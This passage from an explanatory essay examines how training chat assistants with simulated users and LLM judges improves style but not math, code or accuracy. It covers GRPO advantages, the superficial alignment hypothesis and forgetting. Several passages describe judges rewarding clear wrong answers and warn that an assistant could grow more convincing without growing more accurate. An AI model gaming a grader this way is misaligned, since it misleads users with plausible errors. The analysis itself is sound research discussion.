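| Muddled | $587.52 (right) | 6 | −1.12 |
| Muddled | $595.20 (wrong) | 6 | −1.12 |
| Fairly clear | $587.52 (right) | 7 | 0 |

The average score is 7 and the standard deviation is 0.89, so each clear reply gets an advantage of (8 − 7) ÷ 0.89 = +1.12. Training encourages the clear wrong answer as strongly as the clear right one. The advantages average zero among both the right answers and the wrong ones, so training on this group teaches the assistant to be clear but nothing about arithmetic.

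Now suppose the judge notices the error and takes off two points each time. The scores become 8, 6, 6, 4 and 7. The clear right answer's advantage rises to +1.36. The clear wrong answer's advantage falls to −0.15, so training now slightly discourages that answer.

The real judges probably fell between these two cases. One of them, Qwen3-32B, solved 92 percent of the MATH-500 problems in Huang and colleagues' tests, so it could presumably catch many of a 3B model's mistakes if it worked through the problems. But the Berkeley reward is a single score for a whole conversation, so one wrong sum may hardly affect it if the rest is good.

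Style can also badly mislead a judge. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on 1,000 general chat examples and another on 1,000 solved math problems. The math-trained copy got 46.5 percent of a set of grade-school problems right, and the chat-trained copy only 14.7 percent. But when GPT-4o compared their answers, it preferred the chat-trained copy's 84.4 percent of the time and the math-trained copy's 0.24 percent. On multi-step factual questions, however, GPT-4o preferred the more accurate model, by 57 to 20 percent. GPT-4o is an old judge, and a newer one would probably do better on grade-school math.

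The flat results for numbers, code and format on the Berkeley checklist fit this explanation well. A judge can see fairly quickly whether a reply is detailed or balanced, but to check a sum, a program or a 280-character limit, it has to do the calculation, run the code or count the characters. When other teams included correctness in the reward, as Sun and colleagues did for their programming agent, correctness rose.

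The reward can't explain everything, though, because coding scores also rose in Huang and colleagues' empathy training, where the reward had nothing to do with code.

### Whether the simulated user was necessary

Suh and colleagues also tried single-turn training, with the same judges but no simulated user. They used each user message in a real WildChat conversation as a separate starting point, so a conversation with four user messages became four training examples.

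This assistant and the SFTuser-trained one performed about equally well on WildBench. This assistant met 61.0 percent of the criteria, against 61.5 percent for the other, and won 49.3 percent of their direct comparisons, with a margin of error of 2.8 points. It also beat each of the assistants trained with role-playing simulators, winning 57 to 63 percent of comparisons.

An assistant can therefore make the same gain on WildBench without a simulated user. But the judges don't account for all of the gain, because single-turn training uses only messages from real people, which are more realistic than any simulator's. The assistants that practiced with role-playing users had the same judges and did worse. Good judges probably produce most of the gain, and practicing on unrealistic messages reduces it.

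Suh and colleagues reply that WildBench favors single-turn training because both involve writing one response to a fixed conversation history. When they tested the assistants in full conversations with five different simulated users, the SFTuser-trained assistant outscored the single-turn one with each user, by 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100.

Those tests have the opposite bias because they resemble the SFTuser-trained assistant's training. They score whole conversations with simulated users, apparently using the same judges. That assistant's lead over the single-turn one is also small compared with the total gain. With SFTuser2, the learned simulator that none of the assistants had encountered, the original assistant scored 61.1, the single-turn one 80.9 and the SFTuser-trained one 82.8. Single-turn training achieved 91 percent of the gain there, and between 91 and 96 percent with the other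 four simulated users.

The same tests suggest that training with a poor simulator can be worse than training without one. The assistant trained with RPuser3, the best of the main role-playing simulators, scored 76.8 with SFTuser2, 4.1 points below the single-turn assistant. A developer who has real conversations but no realistic simulator might do better to train on those conversations directly.

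### An experiment that varied both the simulator and the grader

The Google and Georgia Tech experiment in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* separates the simulated user from the source of the reward. Before each message, the team's own simulator writes a private assessment that includes a thought about the assistant's last reply, whether the reply followed the instructions, and a rating from 1 to 5. To create training data, the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro infer what users had been thinking in real WildChat conversations, which produced 238,636 assessments. During reinforcement learning, the simulator's rating can replace a judge's score.

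The training runs combined the two sources of reward with role-playing and learned simulators.

| Simulated user | Source of the reward | Satisfaction on WildBench (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (original assistant) | n/a | 28.8 |
| Role-playing | 14B judge | 39.8 |
| Role-playing | Simulator's own rating | 40.5 |
| Learned, messages only | 14B judge | 40.6 |
| Learned, with private assessments | 14B judge | 41.1 |
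| Learned, with private assessments | Simulator's own rating | 41.4 |

Every trained assistant gained at least 11 points, and the best was only 1.7 points ahead of the worst. The researchers conclude that realism is important for training assistants, and the ranking does favor the learned simulators. But the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator and a judge achieved 87 percent of the best assistant's gain. Each assistant took the test three times, with standard deviations as high as 1 point. These don't include the variation between training runs, so the differences between the trained assistants could easily be noise.

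At Berkeley, by contrast, training the same 1.5B model with RPuser2 achieved only 46 percent of the gain from training with SFTuser.

The timing of the reward might help explain this, along with the differences in judges, simulator size and conversation length. The Google reward averaged scores for individual replies, whereas the Berkeley judges scored each whole conversation once. Scoring each reply makes the training more like single-turn training, so the user's reactions may matter less.

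It is unclear why the Google team's 3B judge produced so much smaller gains than its 14B judge. The role-playing simulator that supplied its own ratings was a 4B model from Google's Gemma 3 family, only slightly larger than the 3B Qwen judge. Yet the assistant trained on the simulator's ratings scored 40.5 percent, compared with 32.5 percent for the one trained with the Qwen judge. When both models played users and rated real conversations, their ratings correlated about equally well with people's (0.24 and 0.25). The difference may come from the grading instructions or from some tendency of one of the models.

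The learned simulator's ratings also leave out close fact-checking. The researchers told Gemini to focus on things a person would notice easily, such as format, length and whether the reply covered every part of the request, and not on "deep factual verification". In one example from their instructions, a user asks for the nutritional content of chicken and is satisfied because the reply lists the calories and protein, regardless of whether the figures are right.

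This is a realistic picture of many users, but it does little to train an assistant to get its numbers right. Real WildChat users also complained about factual errors and code that failed when they ran it. A simulator can imitate those complaints, but it doesn't run the code, so it can only guess whether the code would fail.

The paper doesn't break down its WildBench results by quality, so we don't know whether numerical accuracy and code correctness stayed flat there too. Developers still have a reason to use this kind of reward, because dropping the separate judge cut the computation for a training run by more than half. Dropping the judge would also remove any ability it had to notice mistakes.

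### Whether fine-tuning adds ability

Perhaps fine-tuning changes style easily and problem-solving hardly at all, whatever the reward. *LIMA* (2023) introduced a well-known version of this idea, the *Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, which holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities from its initial training on text, and that assistant training mainly teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for assistant training. *LIMA* assembled 1,000 prompts with responses in the style of a helpful assistant.

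*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) reported a split much like the Berkeley one, though it used no simulated users. Open models trained to imitate systems such as ChatGPT improved in style, persona and following instructions, but not much in factuality, coding or problem-solving. Crowd workers' ratings often did not reveal the difference.

Raghavendra and colleagues argue that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification. They fine-tuned raw language models on up to 10,000 or so examples of math, coding, multi-step questions and instruction following, and found that accuracy kept rising with the number of examples:

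accuracy ∝ (number of examples)^(1/*b*)

In math and multi-step answers, formatting mistakes mostly stopped falling after 100 fine-tuning examples, while reasoning mistakes kept falling as the number of examples grew. If fine-tuning taught only format, both should have leveled off together.

Fine-tuning can raise math scores considerably, but the models that improved in these results had trained on solved math problems. The copy of Llama trained on chat examples got only 14.7 percent of the problems right, which is consistent with the idea that training on general chat does little for math.

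Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, defend the hypothesis by making it more precise. They ask how short a computer program could be and still perform a task well, first without a language model and then with access to one:

information in the model about a task = length of the shortest program without the model − length of the shortest program with it

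Nobody can compute the shortest program exactly, so the researchers looked for short ones, for instance by compressing a small set of training examples or a small change to the model's parameters. They tested models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on grade-school math, translation and following instructions. For some of these tasks, adding 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. By comparison, even a 3B model takes up about 6 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

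A short program may still be hard to find. The researchers count the length of the finished program but not the work of finding it, so a long training run could produce a very short addition, which could make the difference between solving a problem and failing.

The hypothesis doesn't by itself predict flat math scores. Training might bring out an ability that a model rarely uses, and the model would then solve more problems. By the definition used here, that would be a gain in underlying capability. The hypothesis therefore explains the Berkeley result only if Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had already learned to use most of its mathematical ability when its developers turned it into a chat model. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it for these assistants.

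It is also unclear how much of an assistant's training is superficial in this sense. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) points out that earlier studies showed that superficial methods work to some degree, but didn't measure how much of the change these methods can account for.

A similar debate concerns reinforcement learning with *verifiable rewards*, in which a program checks whether each answer is right. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes an earlier study in which standard training of this kind often raised models' first-attempt accuracy without increasing the number of problems they could solve given many attempts. Sometimes that number fell, and *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) tries to explain and prevent this.

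Suppose a model solves one problem in 50 percent of attempts and another in 5 percent. Given 100 attempts at each, it would almost certainly solve both. If training raises the first rate to 90 percent and lowers the second to zero, average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 27.5 to 45 percent, but the model can no longer solve the second problem in any number of attempts.

GRPO has particular trouble with very hard problems because it learns only from differences in score among a group of attempts at the same problem. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, a group of five attempts will all fail about 95 percent of the time. They then get the same score, and the model learns nothing from them. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* argues that introducing problems in a planned order can take a model beyond what it could solve before, so the limit may apply only to the standard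 method.

People usually get one answer when they ask an assistant a question, so first-attempt accuracy matters most to them. Even researchers who doubt that reinforcement learning adds new reasoning ability find that it can raise this accuracy when the reward depends on whether the answer is correct. Their work is therefore no reason to think that math scores must stay the same.

### Why training might leave older skills intact

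A complete explanation also has to cover why problem-solving didn't get noticeably worse, because fine-tuning a model on one task often damages its performance on others (*catastrophic forgetting*).

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the main assistant in the Berkeley study. They trained dozens of copies with different settings on math, chemistry questions or tool use, and tested them on six unrelated benchmarks, including one for code and one for general knowledge. As the model got better at its new task, its scores on the unrelated benchmarks hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell substantially with supervised fine-tuning.

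Their explanation is that reinforcement learning is *on-policy*, which means the model learns from answers it has just written. Suppose a model answers in bullet points 60 percent of the time, in plain paragraphs 39 percent and as a list of questions and answers 1 percent. If the judge gives equally high scores to the last two formats, reinforcement learning will mostly make plain paragraphs more common, because the model rarely writes the question-and-answer format. Supervised fine-tuning on question-and-answer examples would push the model toward a format it almost never used, which is a much larger change.

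Shenfeld and colleagues measure the size of the change with the *KL divergence*. It is zero when the trained model gives every possible answer the same probability as the original did, and it grows as their probabilities differ more. The KL divergence on the new task accounted for 71 percent of the variation in how much their language models forgot.

Reinforcement learning also differs from supervised fine-tuning in that it usually learns from bad answers as well as good ones. To find out which difference mattered, the researchers tried an on-policy method that used only correct answers and an offline method that also used wrong ones. The on-policy method caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, while the offline method behaved like supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning also caused no more forgetting than reinforcement learning when its examples came from a model already trained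 with reinforcement learning. The training data seems to matter more than the training algorithm.

This fits the tutoring study by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, in which supervised fine-tuning lowered math scores and reinforcement learning did not. It is also a reason to think it plausible that the Berkeley assistants kept their mathematical ability, since they trained with GRPO on their own replies.

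But this explanation may overstate the effect of on-policy training. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) trained small models to imitate larger ones. Holding everything else fixed, they compared training on the small model's own answers with training on the larger model's. They also varied the *learning rate*, which controls how far each update moves the model. At the lower rate, average scores on seven unrelated tests changed by at most 1.3 points. At a rate five times higher, they fell by 11 to 14 points. The source of the answers made much less difference than the learning rate.

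This suggests that some of the apparent advantage of reinforcement learning could come from smaller updates, though it doesn't refute Shenfeld and colleagues, because imitating a larger model isn't reinforcement learning. The Berkeley learning rate was 0.0000008, less than a tenth of Piskorz and colleagues' lower rate, but the Berkeley assistants went through about 1,200 updates instead of 150. Multiplying the rate by the number of updates gives 0.00096 for Berkeley and 0.0015 for Piskorz and colleagues at their lower rate. On this very rough measure, the Berkeley training was gentle enough that one wouldn't expect much forgetting from either kind of data.

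Reinforcement learning doesn't always preserve older skills. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained image-and-text models on a series of recent tasks, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. With standard reinforcement learning, the models lost some of what they learned on earlier tasks.

GRPO often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, as it did at Berkeley. Luo and colleagues found that the penalty didn't prevent forgetting, and they argue that this is because it compares the two models only on the current task. The Berkeley penalty applied to ordinary chat, so it would protect mathematical ability only to the extent that those conversations resemble math problems. However, the Berkeley training was a single stage, not a long series of tasks.

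Luo and colleagues also warn that old tests can make forgetting look milder than it is. A model may have seen similar material many times in its initial training, which could make the tested skills easier to keep. GSM8K, which many of these studies use, dates from 2021, so newer problems would give a stricter test of whether later training harms mathematical ability.

Small updates can explain why a skill didn't get worse, but not why it failed to improve. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, GRPO made the same 3B model better at math when the reward checked its answers, so neither the model's size nor the algorithm prevented improvement. This is probably the best evidence that the Berkeley reward is a large part of why numerical accuracy stayed flat, although training on math problems instead of general chat must also have helped the model in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments.

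### Predictions for larger models and checked answers

Larger assistants and rewards that check answers should help distinguish these explanations, because they lead to somewhat different predictions.

| Explanation | With a larger assistant | With a reward that checks answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The judge misses mistakes | The split remains, and may grow unless the judge also improves | Correctness rises |
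| The judge matters more than the simulated user | Leaving out the simulated user still makes little difference | On fully stated problems, correctness rises about as much without a simulated user |
| Training brings out existing abilities | Manner changes with little training, and math improves only if the model was not already using its full ability | First-attempt accuracy rises, but the model solves few problems that it could never solve before |
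| Small updates preserve older skills | The model forgets even less | The rewarded skill improves, and unrelated skills stay about the same |

The judge's limits should matter more as assistants improve. A 32B judge can catch many of a 3B assistant's errors, but an assistant as good as its judge will make mistakes the judge would also make. The assistant could then become more convincing without becoming more accurate. A developer could partly avoid this by giving the judge the correct answer or letting it run code, so it doesn't have to solve the problem itself.

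Some evidence suggests that larger models forget less. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned models of different sizes on GSM8K and found that the larger ones kept more of their earlier safety and helpfulness. Shenfeld and colleagues leave open whether their results hold for the largest models. In Huang and colleagues' empathy training, math scores stayed flat on average from 7B to 32B. That result is consistent with several of the explanations, so it does little to distinguish between them.

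It is less clear that larger models have less to gain in problem-solving. In Raghavendra and colleagues' experiments, the larger models started ahead and often improved faster as the number of examples grew. If that also holds for reinforcement learning, a much larger assistant's math score might rise even if a 3B assistant's stays flat, especially if the reward checks answers.

A direct test would be to train four copies of the same assistant on math problems. A judge without an answer key would reward two of them, and a program that checks the answer would reward the other two. In each pair, one copy would practice with a simulated user and the other would write single replies to fixed conversation histories. If the reward is the main reason manner changes while problem-solving does not, both copies with checked answers should improve on fully stated problems, and the other two should mostly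 become clearer. The effect of the simulated user should appear on problems with a missing detail, because only the copies that practiced with a simulated user would have learned what happens after they ask a question.
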